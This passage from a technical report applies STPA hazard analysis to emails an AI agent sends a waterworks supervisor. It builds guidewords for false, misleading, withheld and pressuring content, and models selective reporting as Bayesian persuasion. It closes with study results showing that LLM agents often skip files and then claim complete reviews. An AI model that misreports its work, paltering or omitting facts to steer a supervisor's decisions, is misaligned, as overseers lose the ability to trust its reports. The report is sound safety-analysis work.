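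It makes sense to do the 24 cells first in every case, because they need no draft of the agent's emails and an analyst can do them before the agent exists. They also show that all three decisions are safe in three of the eight states (standby ready, and the duty pump not failing at a time of high demand), so in those states no email can cause H-1 through the supervisor's decision that night. Leaving those states out cuts the finer table from 864 cells to 540. The finer division is worth the extra work when someone has to write rules for the agent's text, or when the agent writes often enough that unsafe wordings will eventually come up. It isn't worth it when the danger depends only on the context. For example, the emailed report in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is unsafe whenever validation errors remain, so one class is enough.

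Thomas requires the values of a variable to cover every case, though they need not be detailed. For example, "open" and "closed" are not a complete list for a door, because a door can be partly open. The finer division has a similar gap. "The standby should be ready" neither states the fact outright nor leaves it out, and an email can also contradict itself. An analyst can add a fourth value, "stated unclearly", which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 classes per state, or classify each hedged sentence by what the supervisor would conclude from it.

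Sorting real emails into the classes also takes judgement. In its 2:10 email, the agent reported a 6% drop in the duty pump's flow, said that the standby was ready, and urged waiting. The email clearly leaves out demand, but an experienced supervisor might think "dropped 6%" states that the pump is failing, while a new one might not. The sentence about the standby was right at 2:10 but wrong once the contractor had started the overhaul at 6:00, so the class has to depend on the state when the supervisor decides, not when the agent writes.

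Sorting the messages with software still involves judgement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translating free text into formal structures introduces errors of meaning. People have the same trouble, and Carlucci and colleagues count the grouping of loss scenarios among the steps that depend on an analyst's interpretation. The division guarantees that every email has a place, but two analysts may put the same email in different places.

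### Whose beliefs may appear in the context

The definition of an unsafe email includes the supervisor's beliefs b, which seems to break STPA's rule that a controller's beliefs do not belong in the context. The supervisor is a controller, at least of the chlorine dosing, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude those beliefs.

But the rule exists because a controller can't tell which of its own beliefs are mistaken. When the unsafe control action is the agent's, the agent is the source controller and the supervisor takes the place of the controlled process. The context may include states of the controlled process, so it may include what the supervisor believes. Whether the supervisor believes the standby is ready is a fact about the control room that doesn't depend on the standby's actual state, and the agent could find it out by asking. Leveson and Thomas themselves describe automation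 that models the person in charge, such as cars that try to detect an intoxicated or inattentive driver.

A correct statement is therefore "The agent provides an email that reports the failing duty pump and leaves out the standby, while the standby is not ready and the supervisor believes it is [H-1]." The statement "The agent provides an email that calls the standby ready when the agent wrongly believes that it is" is incorrect because it includes the agent's error, which belongs in the fourth step as a cause.

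The argument works only if the email counts as a control action. If the analyst labels it feedback, the supervisor is the controller, and the supervisor's false belief moves to the fourth step as well.

Including these beliefs in the context also affects the design. Thomas points out that a controller can avoid a hazardous context only if its process model contains the variables that define that context. The waterworks agent reads pumps and flow meters but gets no information about what the supervisor believes. So either the plant must give the agent feedback on this, for example by having the supervisor confirm which pumps are usable, or the agent's emails must be safe whatever the supervisor believed beforehand.

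### The assumed reader

Applied literally, STPA's worst-case rule makes the analysis of messages useless, because the worst possible reader can misread anything. A supervisor may read "the standby is not ready, call the engineer" and switch to the standby. Every email, even a perfect one, is therefore unsafe in the five states where some decision is unsafe. Silence is unsafe in those states too, because a supervisor capable of anything may also do the wrong thing unprompted. By Thomas's contradiction check, the agent must then neither send an email nor fail to send one.

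A better approach is to assume, in the third step, that the supervisor understands plain sentences but won't open the sensor screens or phone a colleague to catch an error in an email. Analysts treat a brake command the same way. They don't count on a pilot to catch an error, but they do assume that the brakes slow the aircraft when commanded. In the fourth step, they examine how a correct command can fail to take effect. Misreading a clear email is then a loss scenario for that step, like the wet runway that kept the thrust reversers locked.

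That still leaves a good deal to specify, including what the supervisor assumes about facts the email leaves out and how much weight a recommendation carries. *Engineering for humans*, France's 2017 thesis applying STPA to the automated parking system, notes that STPA gives no extensive guidance on why people behave as they do. France's own method provides some, but for explaining unsafe actions in the fourth step. For the third step, the analyst has to write a description of the reader.

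Two hypothetical versions of the supervisor show how much this matters across the 864 cells. Both believe whatever the email states and, where it omits something, assume an ordinary night, with the duty pump fine, demand low and the standby ready. The first follows the decision rule and ignores any urging. The second does whatever the email urges and uses the rule only when the email urges nothing.

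| Assumed supervisor | Unsafe cells out of 864 |
|---|---|
| Follows the rule, ignores urging | 256 |
| Obeys urging, otherwise follows the rule | 226 |
| Could be either of these two | 328 |
| Could misread anything | 540 |

These are counts of classes, not probabilities, so we can't conclude from them that the obedient supervisor is safer. For the obedient supervisor, 72 cells are unsafe that are safe for the rule-follower. In one of them, an email gets all three facts right but urges waiting when the duty pump is failing, demand is high and the standby is not ready. The rule-follower reads the facts and calls the engineer, while the obedient supervisor waits.

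Omissions also do the most damage in that state. Of the 27 patterns of facts, only the one that states all three correctly leads the rule-follower to a safe decision. If the email doesn't mention the pump, the supervisor assumes that it is fine and waits. The supervisor also waits if the email leaves out the demand, and switches to a pump that can't run if it leaves out the standby. If the rule-follower instead assumes the worst about every omitted fact, the unsafe cells fall from 256 to 200, but the supervisor then calls out the engineer after every email without facts, a habit that no training course will sustain for long.

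Because readers differ, it is probably sensible to specify a small set of reader types and treat a class of messages as unsafe if it is unsafe for any of them. At the waterworks, this means the 328 cells, until someone has reason to add another kind of supervisor, such as one who reads only the first line. The set is then an explicit assumption that the plant can check against the people it employs.

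### Harms that bypass the decision

Some messages do harm whatever the reader decides. An email that gives a contractor a password to the pump controls does harm as soon as it arrives, even if the contractor deletes it. The decision-based classes will miss this harm because every decision in the table may still be safe. Such messages need a separate hazard and only two classes for each receiver: emails that contain something this receiver should not have, and emails that don't. The approach of Doshi and colleagues suits these cases because it turns safety requirements into rules about which data may flow where, so nobody has to predict what a reader will do.

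When a program acts on a message, the message takes effect without going through a person's beliefs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, warns that a wrong or manipulated output can drive physical equipment past its limits, and recommends certified safety filters between the model and the equipment. A more modest example is the plant software that clears an alarm when the agent writes that the alarm is closed. The analyst can class such messages by the command that the software extracts from them. They can be easier to analyse than an email to a person, because the analyst can read the software's rules or run it. This advantage largely disappears if the receiving program is itself a language model, like the calendar agent, because the analyst must again make assumptions about the reader.

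Other harms build up over many messages. Suppose the agent falsely reports a failing duty pump and an unready standby at a time of high demand. The supervisor calls out the engineer for nothing, and the table counts each such false alarm as safe. After the third one in a month, the supervisor may no longer believe these reports, and the next one may be true. An analyst can account for this by adding a fourth variable to the context, whether the supervisor still believes the agent's warnings, which doubles the number of states from eight to sixteen.

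## Building a list of guidewords for content

An email can get all three facts right, urge nothing and mention that the manager is tired of call-outs. Its content falls into a safe class, but the supervisor may decide to wait after reading it. To notice this problem, an analyst needs guidewords, which are fixed prompts to apply to every message. Engineers have listed guidewords for pipes and software, and people who study language have made similar lists of what can go wrong in conversation.

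### The engineers' lists

The best-known guidewords come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in industries that process fluids. A team divides a design into parts, writes down what the designer intended for each part, and uses the guidewords to imagine departures from that intention. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) lists seven basic guidewords. The last two columns of the table apply them to the waterworks.

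| Guideword | Meaning | Chlorine dosing line | The agent's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing the designer intended happens | No chlorine flows | The agent sends nothing |
| More | Too much of it | Chlorine flows too fast | The email runs to three pages |
| Less | Too little of it | Chlorine flows too slowly | The email is one line long |
| As well as | Something extra comes with it | A contaminant flows with the chlorine | A report on the pump includes a remark about the manager's mood |
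| Part of | Some of it is absent | Water flows with no chlorine in it | The email covers the duty pump but not the standby |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Mains water flows back up the line | The email calls the standby ready when it is not |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The tank holds another chemical | The email is about a different pump |

Four more words cover timing and order: early, late, before and after. A team may add its own words, but only before the examination starts.

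Each guideword applies to a property, such as the temperature or flow in a pipe. The team pairs every word with every property in a grid, and some of the pairs are meaningless. According to IEC, the result is comprehensive only if the properties cover everything the designer intended and the words cover every possible deviation. The choice of properties is partly subjective. An engineer has a good idea of what they are for a pipe, but "more" can't be applied to an email until somebody decides what there could be more of, such as length or, less obviously, urgency.

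Analysts using HAZOP also judge a design against its intention, whereas those using STPA judge it against hazards. An email can be written as its designer intended and still lead to an unsafe decision, and a three-page email may do no harm even if it is longer than intended. An analyst can therefore use the guidewords to suggest faults and the hazards to decide which faults matter.

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, faced a similar problem with software. It was unclear whether HAZOP's words would make sense for data, so he based a new set on research into how computers fail. His method, Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), examines each flow of information with five guidewords:

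- **Omission:** the information never arrives.
- **Commission:** information arrives when the system does not require it.
- **Early:** it arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
- **Late:** it arrives too late, in either sense.
- **Value:** the information is wrong.

Pumfrey offers variants of most of these. For example, an omission can be total or partial, and a commission can be a repeat or entirely spurious. He found no general prompts for "value", because wrong values depend too much on the application, but nearly everything that can be wrong with an email that arrives on time is a matter of value. His first draft did split wrong values into those the receiver could detect and those it could not, and that distinction works for emails too. Any supervisor would suspect a reported residual of 500 mg/L, but could not tell from the message alone whether "the standby pump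 is ready" was true.

Two of Pumfrey's rules carry over directly. First, if the receiver uses parts of a block of data for different purposes, the analyst should examine each part separately. This applies to an email that reports on the pump, the standby and the demand, because a supervisor uses each part for a different purpose. Second, when a fault fits two guidewords, the analyst can choose either, as long as similar cases get the same treatment. For example, a record with one element missing can be classed as a partial omission or a wrong value.

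For communications systems, though, Pumfrey recommends treating the whole content of a message as one item. Analysts can't work out the effect of every damaged conversation in a telephone exchange, so they assume that the damaged call is one to the emergency services. This is sensible for an exchange, which only has to deliver the call. The waterworks agent also writes its messages, so its analyst can't treat their content as one item.

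### Maxims of conversation

The philosopher Grice made much finer distinctions about content in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate by making each contribution suit the purpose of the exchange at that stage. He divided this principle into four categories of maxims.

| Category | Maxims | A breach at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | The agent leaves out that the standby is not ready |
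| Quality | Try to say what is true: nothing you believe is false, nothing you lack adequate evidence for | The agent calls the standby ready without checking |
| Relation | Be relevant | The supervisor asks about the pump and the agent describes the filters |
| Manner | Be clear: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly | The agent writes "it should hold", which could refer to the pump or to the residual |

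Grice argued that people can convey more than their words literally state because listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and look for a reason behind each remark. Suppose the agent mentions, unprompted, that the contractor inspected the standby in March. The supervisor will probably assume that the inspection matters tonight and conclude that the standby is usable. Grice noted that surplus information can mislead hearers in this way, because they may think there must be some point to it. The agent's remark is true, so an analyst who checks only for wrong values will miss the problem.

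A speaker can fail to follow a maxim in several ways. They can violate it quietly, which may mislead the listener, opt out openly by saying that they cannot tell you more, or break it so blatantly that the listener looks for another meaning. Two maxims can also clash, as when the supervisor asks whether the standby works and the agent has no adequate evidence either way. Quiet violations are the most dangerous kind in a hazard analysis. If the agent instead opts out by writing "I cannot see the standby's status", the supervisor at least knows what is missing.

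In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack based his theory of deception, Information Manipulation Theory, on Grice's maxims. He argued that deceivers covertly breach the maxims by adjusting how much relevant information they give, including false information, bringing in irrelevant matters, or being vague. A deceptive message can therefore consist entirely of true statements. *DECOR* (2026) uses the theory to audit deception by language models.

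In *Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026), Morrison and colleagues tested a later version of the theory on deceptive messages. In data from two institutions, falsehood was more common than breaches of Manner, which were more common than irrelevance. This ranking is a poor guide to which guidewords matter most for an AI agent, because the agent's misleading sentences may be accidental.

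The maxims also need adjusting to cover accidents. Grice's rule against saying what you believe to be false concerns the speaker's beliefs, and McCornack's covert breaches concern what the speaker conceals. An STPA analyst considers the agent's beliefs only in the fourth step, so the guideword has to be "the message states something false", whether the agent lied, guessed or relied on a broken sensor.

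*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026), a study of language models working together, takes a similar approach. It uses the maxims to describe accidental rule-breaking and omissions without attributing intent to the models. It calls these "floutings", but Grice kept that word for blatant breaches, and most accidental ones would be closer to his quiet violations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the maxims to generate test questions. Each type of question deliberately manipulates one or more maxims, much as an analyst uses a guideword.

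### Where the lists overlap and where they stop

Lining the four lists up takes some judgement, and another analyst might move a few of these entries.

| Fault in a message | HAZOP | SHARD | Grice | McCornack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | No | Omission | None | None |
| A message arrives that nobody needed | More | Commission | Quantity (too much) | None |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Early, late, before, after | Early, late | Manner (be orderly), in part | None |
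| Needed content is absent | Less, part of | Omission (partial) | Quantity (too little) | Amount |
| Content is surplus or irrelevant | More, as well as | Value | Quantity (too much), Relation, Manner (be brief) | Irrelevance |
| Content is false | Reverse, other than | Value | Quality (falsehood) | Falsehood |
| A claim lacks evidence | None | None | Quality (evidence) | None |
| Content is obscure or ambiguous | None | None | Manner | Vagueness |
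| Content puts pressure on the receiver | None | None | None | None |

The first three rows need no new guidewords, because STPA's four types already cover absence and timing. The engineers' lists cover only values, so they miss the problem in the row on evidence. If the agent correctly guesses that the standby is ready, no value is wrong, but the supervisor is relying on a guess.

The engineers' lists also have no word for ambiguity, which is understandable because a chlorine flow is never ambiguous. Pumfrey's guideword "value" doesn't help analysts find ambiguity either, because an ambiguous sentence has no single value to check.

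None of the lists has an entry for pressure. Grice's list omits it because he wrote the maxims as if the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information. He called this "too narrow" and said that the scheme needs to cover influencing or directing what other people do. He also mentioned that people observe social maxims, such as being polite, but left them out. McCornack's theory has the same gap because it is about deception, and pressure can work with nothing hidden. For example, "The manager is tired of call-outs" may be true, clear and brief. An analyst could object that it is irrelevant to whether the pump needs attention, but the supervisor has to deal with the manager and may reasonably find it very relevant.

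HAZOP can get around this if the team lists urgency, or what the reader personally stands to lose, as a property of the email. The guidewords "more" and "as well as" will then lead them to consider pressure. The gap is therefore in the list of properties rather than the guidewords, and an analyst can fill it by working out which properties of a message can affect a decision.

### How STPA divides up the person who decides

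STPA's own extensions offer some help with this. The most direct seems to be the checklist prompt "incorrect" in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. The paper's running example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. One hazard is that it recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions, which is a fault of content. But the paper applies the checklist to a different action, in which data scientists change the language model or its prompts. The two unsafe control actions it lists are making the change too early and making it too late. These are faults of timing, so the example doesn't show how an analyst would use "incorrect".

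Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, used models of perception and thinking to add two categories of cause to the analysis of human controllers, making five in total. The new categories are flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, and "inappropriate affordance of action", where an affordance is what a situation allows or invites somebody to do. Thornberry also reorganised three of the five categories around process states, the properties of the system and its surroundings that determine whether an action is safe. When he applied the new categories to the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed aircraft manoeuvre, he found causes that an earlier STPA analysis had not listed.

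France's thesis on automated parking separates choosing an action from forming beliefs, and divides beliefs into those about the current state of the process, those about how the process behaves, and those about the surroundings. At the waterworks, "the duty pump is failing" would be a belief about state, and "a weak pump can cope with a slow flow" would be a belief about behaviour. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, extends France's work from operators to managers and organisations. She provides templates for analysts without training in human factors, because engineers often wrongly assume that being human qualifies them to spot human factors problems.

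These extensions mainly serve the fourth step. Harrington's chapter on human factors covers unsafe control actions in less than a page and loss scenarios in about thirty. An analyst of messages needs much the same categories a step earlier, when examining what the agent does to the person. The extensions also leave the analyst to decide where some things belong. Beliefs about who sent a message, for instance, would have to go under France's "surroundings", and they matter far more for an email than for a dial.

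### A list derived from the control loop

The following list is this report's own, and nobody has tested it. It is based on the steps between the message and the decision. The supervisor has to notice the message and find time to think about it. They judge who is speaking and how far to trust them. They update their beliefs about the plant, their options and who is allowed to decide. Then they weigh the options. A message can interfere at each of these steps, which gives five properties: the process, the options and authority, the goals and costs, attention and time, and the speaker.

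Comparing the lists suggests four deviations to cross with them. "Wrong" covers HAZOP's "reverse" and "other than", along with Grice's maxim against falsehood. "Missing" covers partial omissions, and "excessive" covers surplus and irrelevant content. "Ambiguous" comes from Grice's maxim of Manner. Claims without evidence go under "excessive" for the speaker, since the writer claims more certainty than they have.

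| Property | Deviation | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Wrong | Would the receiver come away with a false belief about the process? |
| Process | Missing | Does the message leave out a fact about the process that the decision depends on? |
| Process | Excessive | Does an unneeded detail suggest something about the process that is not so? |
| Process | Ambiguous | Could two careful receivers draw different conclusions about the process? |
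| Options and authority | Wrong | Does the message misstate what the receiver can do, or who may decide it? |
| Options and authority | Missing | Does the message leave out a safe option? |
| Options and authority | Excessive | Does the message list so many options that the safe one is hard to pick out? |
| Options and authority | Ambiguous | Could the receiver confuse an order with a suggestion, or think that somebody else is acting? |
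| Goals and costs | Wrong | Does the message misstate what an option would cost, risk or achieve? |
| Goals and costs | Missing | Does the message leave out a cost or risk of the option it favours? |
| Goals and costs | Excessive | Does fear, guilt, blame or flattery give a consideration more weight than the facts support? |
| Goals and costs | Ambiguous | Does the message hint at a consequence without stating it? |
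| Attention and time | Wrong | Does the message give a false deadline, or draw attention to the wrong thing? |
| Attention and time | Missing | Does the message leave out when the decision is due or when the advice expires? |
| Attention and time | Excessive | Does the length or number of messages use up the time or patience that the decision needs? |
| Attention and time | Ambiguous | Could the receiver be unsure how urgent the matter is? |
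| Speaker | Wrong | Would the receiver be mistaken about who wrote or approved the message, or what the writer will do next? |
| Speaker | Missing | Does the message leave out where a claim comes from, or how old it is, when this would change the decision? |
| Speaker | Excessive | Does the message claim more certainty or status than the writer has? |
| Speaker | Ambiguous | Could the receiver be unsure who vouches for a claim? |

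Pressure needs more than one guideword. Invented deadlines and repetition come under attention and time, emotion and veiled threats under goals and costs, and borrowed status under the speaker. The agent's apology for troubling the supervisor again was hard to link to the hazard, but an analyst can now ask specifically whether guilt makes another call-out seem a greater burden than it is.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, has a similar grid. It crosses three mechanisms (fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", such as using a real citation out of context) with seven things a model can deceive people about. Two of the seven, promises and stated objectives, apply only if the model is pursuing a goal. That restriction is fair for a study of deception, but in hazard analysis a broken promise matters even if a scheduling bug caused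 it, so the "wrong" question about the speaker includes what the speaker will do next.

The six-sentence email from 2:10 a.m. had six combinations of sentence and receiver that were control actions or in doubt. At twenty questions each, the email needs 120. Some of these will not make sense, particularly when the receiver is a program such as the calendar agent. HAZOP leaders save time by choosing the useful questions in advance. For a new list, it is safer to follow Pumfrey, who has the analyst write "not applicable" in the record instead of skipping the guideword, so that a colleague can disagree.

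The list has limits that more questions of this kind won't remove. All five properties concern the reader's decision, so the list won't help analysts find an email that does harm just by disclosing a password. Some faults fit two cells, as in SHARD, and analysts will need a convention for classifying them. The list also depends on one account of how people decide, and an analyst who started from Thornberry's categories might well end up with other properties. Pumfrey says his own guidewords will almost certainly fail to suggest some possible deviations, and there is no reason to expect better of this list.

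### The row for "I recommend waiting"

In an ordinary STPA table, the recommendation to wait gets one row with an entry for each type of unsafe control action. Three of the entries need no guidewords:

- **Not provided:** The agent does not provide a recommendation to wait while demand is low, the standby is not ready and the supervisor believes that it is [H-1].
- **Too early, too late or in the wrong order:** The agent provides a recommendation to wait too early, before the evening demand has fallen, while the duty pump is failing [H-1].
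- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** The agent leaves a recommendation to wait in force too long, after demand has risen, while the duty pump is failing [H-1].

The "not provided" entry matters because a supervisor who has noticed the weak duty pump may switch to a standby that can't run unless advised to wait. The entry is easy to miss because waiting seems to be what happens when nobody recommends anything. The last entry applies only because "until the day shift" gives the recommendation a duration.

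The guidewords apply to the remaining type, "provided". Each cell below completes the statement "The agent provides a recommendation to wait that ... while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1]."

| Property | Wrong | Missing | Excessive | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | calls the duty pump sound | leaves out the demand | adds that the contractor inspected the duty pump in March | describes the flow as "a little down" |
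| Options and authority | states that only the manager may call out an engineer | does not mention the engineer | lists eight options, with the call-out last | reads as if the manager had already decided |
| Goals and costs | triples the price of a call-out | leaves out that people could fall ill | dwells on the manager's anger about the last call-out | warns that a call-out "would be noticed" |
| Attention and time | gives the supervisor four hours to decide | does not say when the advice expires | is the ninth email of the night | advises waiting "for now" |
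| Speaker | claims that the engineer agrees, though nobody asked | does not say that the flow reading is two hours old | presents one meter reading as a full diagnosis | states that "we" have checked the pump |

The table is redundant for the obedient supervisor, because recommending waiting in this context is unsafe however the agent words it. But the rule-follower will wait only if something in the email besides the recommendation has an effect, and the cells list possibilities for what that might be.

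The cells also matter when waiting is the right advice. At 2:10 a.m. demand is low, so the supervisor can safely wait even with a failing duty pump. If the agent does not say that its advice holds only until demand rises, the supervisor may still be following it at 6 a.m., when the town wakes up and the weak pump can no longer keep the residual above 0.2 mg/L.

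## Finding false, misleading and withheld content

Many of the guideword questions are about whether the supervisor would come away with a wrong belief. The agent's email can cause this by stating something false, by giving a false picture with true sentences, or by leaving out a fact that the decision depends on. Analysts need to tell these apart because a check that catches one will often miss another.

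### Three emails from the waterworks

One night, the supervisor knows the duty pump is failing and asks whether the standby can take over. The agent replies that the standby is ready when it isn't, and the supervisor switches pumps.

On another night, the duty pump passes a test at midnight and begins to fail at four. At six, when demand is already high, the supervisor asks whether the pump is all right. The agent replies, "It passed its midnight test," and the supervisor waits.

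A week later, firefighters start drawing heavily on the mains at 3 a.m. The agent reports that the duty pump is failing and the standby is not ready, but doesn't mention the high demand. The supervisor assumes demand is as low as it usually is at that hour, and waits.

In the five-part form, the unsafe control actions (UCAs) are:

| Part | False statement | Misleading truth | Withheld fact |
|---|---|---|---|
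| Source | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Type | provides | provides | provides |
| Control action | an email that calls the standby ready | an email that answers a question about the duty pump with its midnight test result | an email that reports on both pumps and leaves out the demand |
| Context | while the standby is not ready and the supervisor believes that the duty pump is failing | while the duty pump is failing and demand is high | while the duty pump is failing, the standby is not ready, demand is high and the supervisor believes that it is low |
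| Link to hazard | H-1 | H-1 | H-1 |

The false statement is the easiest to find, because the analyst can compare one sentence with one fact. If the agent had guessed that the standby pump was ready and been right, its message would not have been an unsafe control action, because switching pumps would have been safe that night.

The reply about the midnight test is misleading, though nothing in it is false. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which is passively failing to disclose something relevant. In one of their examples, a recruiter negotiating with the only suitable candidate truthfully tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews.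 She concludes that the recruiter has other good candidates.

To catch a palter, the analyst has to check both each sentence and what the supervisor would conclude from the whole email. Rogers and colleagues found that negotiators who paltered pointed to the truth of their statements, while the people they misled pointed to the false impression and judged paltering about as unethical as lying outright. The misled people also judged it more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question. In a hazard analysis, a direct question matters because a supervisor who has asked and received an answer has little reason left to open the sensor screens.

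Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paltering paper, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her collaborators have since disclosed where the data in their joint papers came from. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper state that she helped collect data for only one of its two pilot studies, and the fourth does not know. The definition of paltering doesn't depend on any of the data.

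The UCA for the withheld fact has a longer context than the other two. Rogers and colleagues point out that an omission deceives only if the other person already holds a mistaken belief or fails to ask. They cite an earlier negotiation experiment over a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who didn't ask directly never heard about the fault. The same email would have been harmless if the supervisor had known about the fire, so a UCA for a withheld fact has to name the belief that the email leaves uncorrected.

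Most palters also leave something out, so paltering and withholding overlap. A rough way to separate them is to delete the true statement and ask whether the supervisor would be better informed without it. Without the sentence about the midnight test, the supervisor would have no answer and would probably look at the sensors. Deleting any sentence from the 3 a.m. email makes it worse, and only adding the demand repairs it.

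### Why a withheld fact belongs under "providing"

The 3 a.m. email doesn't belong under "not providing", even though the agent left the demand out of it. STPA's types describe whether the controller gave the control action, and the agent did send the email. The statement "The agent does not provide an email while the duty pump is failing and demand is high" is therefore untrue of that night. The constraint that follows from it is that the agent must send an email in this situation, which the agent had already done.

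A partial email can also be more dangerous than no email. Suppose that the duty pump is failing, the standby is not ready and demand is low. A supervisor who hears nothing waits, which is safe at low demand. If the agent reports the failing pump but not the state of the standby, the supervisor assumes that the standby is ready and switches to a pump that can't run. An analyst who considered only "not providing" would miss this hazard, because sending no email is safe in this state. The analyst would find it only by asking what could be wrong with an email that the agent sends.

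If the plant makes the agent fill in a form with separate fields for the two pumps and the demand, the analyst can also reasonably treat each field as its own control action. An empty demand field is then a case of "not providing". Leveson and Thomas let the analyst choose how finely to describe a control action. This approach works only because the form has a fixed list of fields. An ordinary email has no such list, and an analyst who lists the acts in it will not list the missing ones. For free text, it is better to start with the list of facts that the decision depends on.

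Facts that change after the agent has sent an email need different treatment. If demand was low when the agent wrote and rose an hour later, the email left out nothing. The missing second email is an ordinary "not providing" case: "the agent does not provide an update after demand has risen".

### Selective reports and a perfectly rational reader

A careful supervisor may be able to allow for an agent's selective reporting, but only up to a point. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this limit applies even to a perfectly rational reader. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run, but must report the outcome honestly.

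The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those she convicts are innocent. She convicts them even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, because an incriminating result still makes guilt as likely as innocence.

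The same reasoning applies to the waterworks. Suppose the standby pump is out for repair all winter, so on high-demand nights the supervisor can only wait or call out the engineer. The duty pump is failing on 30% of these nights. The supervisor considers one unsafe wait as bad as paying for ten call-outs, and so waits only if the probability of a failing pump is at most 0.1.

The agent runs a check that never flags a sound pump but misses 7 of every 27 failures, or about 26%. The cause might simply be an alarm threshold set a little high to avoid waking the engineer. When the check finds nothing, the agent truthfully writes that it has nothing to flag. The table compares this reporting rule with others over 90 high-demand nights, on 27 of which the pump is failing.

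| What the agent reports | Nights the supervisor waits | Unsafe waits | Call-outs | Total cost, in call-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ever | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| All 27 failures | 63 (70%) | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 20 of the 27 failures | 70 (78%) | 7 (7.8%) | 20 | 90 |
| 19 of the 27 failures | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

If the agent reports 20 failures, it has nothing to flag on the 63 nights when the pump is sound and on 7 nights when it is failing. The chance that the pump is failing after such an email is 7 in 70, or exactly 0.1, so the supervisor waits. If the agent misses one more failure, the chance rises to 8 in 71, or about 0.11, and the supervisor calls out the engineer every night. (Even rounding 7 in 27 up to 26% takes the chance to 0.1003, just over the limit.)

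In general, let p be the probability that the pump is failing, t the highest probability at which the supervisor will wait, and q the share of failures that the agent leaves out. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure after a "nothing to flag" email is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

Setting this equal to t gives the largest share of failures that the agent can leave out while the supervisor still waits:

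q = t(1 − p) / (p(1 − t)).

With p = 0.3 and t = 0.1, q is 7/27, or about 26%. If the pump fails on 20% of nights, q rises to 44%. If it fails on 10% of nights or fewer, the agent can leave out every failure, because the supervisor would have waited even without any email. So the supervisor's rationality gives less protection when the pump is more reliable.

The last column of the table shows that the supervisor is exactly as badly off with the selective reports as with none, while whoever wanted fewer call-outs benefits. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the sender has chosen the best reporting rule for its own purposes, a receiver who is still uncertain after a report is effectively indifferent between two actions.

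The result assumes that the supervisor knows the reporting rule. In a review of later research, Kamenica (2019) describes the decision makers in these models as understanding how the information is generated. Few night supervisors know how many failures their alarm software misses. A supervisor who wrongly thinks the agent flags every failure will wait after every "nothing to flag" email, however many failures the agent leaves out. If it leaves out all of them, the supervisor waits on all 90 nights, and 27 of those waits are unsafe. So 7.8% is the most that selective reporting can achieve against a supervisor who knows the rule, and an uninformed supervisor can do much worse.

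The model also assumes that the agent keeps to its rule, an assumption that *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes. In its running example, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message chosen by the country's leader, and firms can't tell which one they are reading. Suppose the waterworks agent promises to flag every failure, but on some share of nights writes "nothing to flag" whatever it has found. By the same calculation, once that share passes 7 in 27, a supervisor who knows about it stops believing the reassurance and calls out the engineer every night. The plant is then safe but pays for 90 call-outs, so its managers will soon want a different arrangement.

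An analyst using STPA can write the UCA without the probabilities: "The agent provides a 'nothing to flag' email while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1]." Training the supervisor to be more sceptical would not prevent the seven unsafe waits, because the supervisor already makes the best possible use of the emails. The option of such training is therefore no reason to cross the UCA out, and the agent's reporting rule has to change.

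### How often agents misreport their own work

There is little evidence about agents that report on pumps, but a good deal about agents that report on their own work. The two kinds of report are related, because an agent that says "the standby is ready" is often also saying that it checked the standby.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each collection contained one to four planted defects and was small enough for the models to read in full. The researchers compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

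The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading in 80.4% of cases. The researchers used another language model to sort the reports, which fell into four groups:

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
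| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete and could have somebody finish it. If an analyst looks only at the quality of the work, these agents seem the worst of the four groups, although their reports are the least dangerous.

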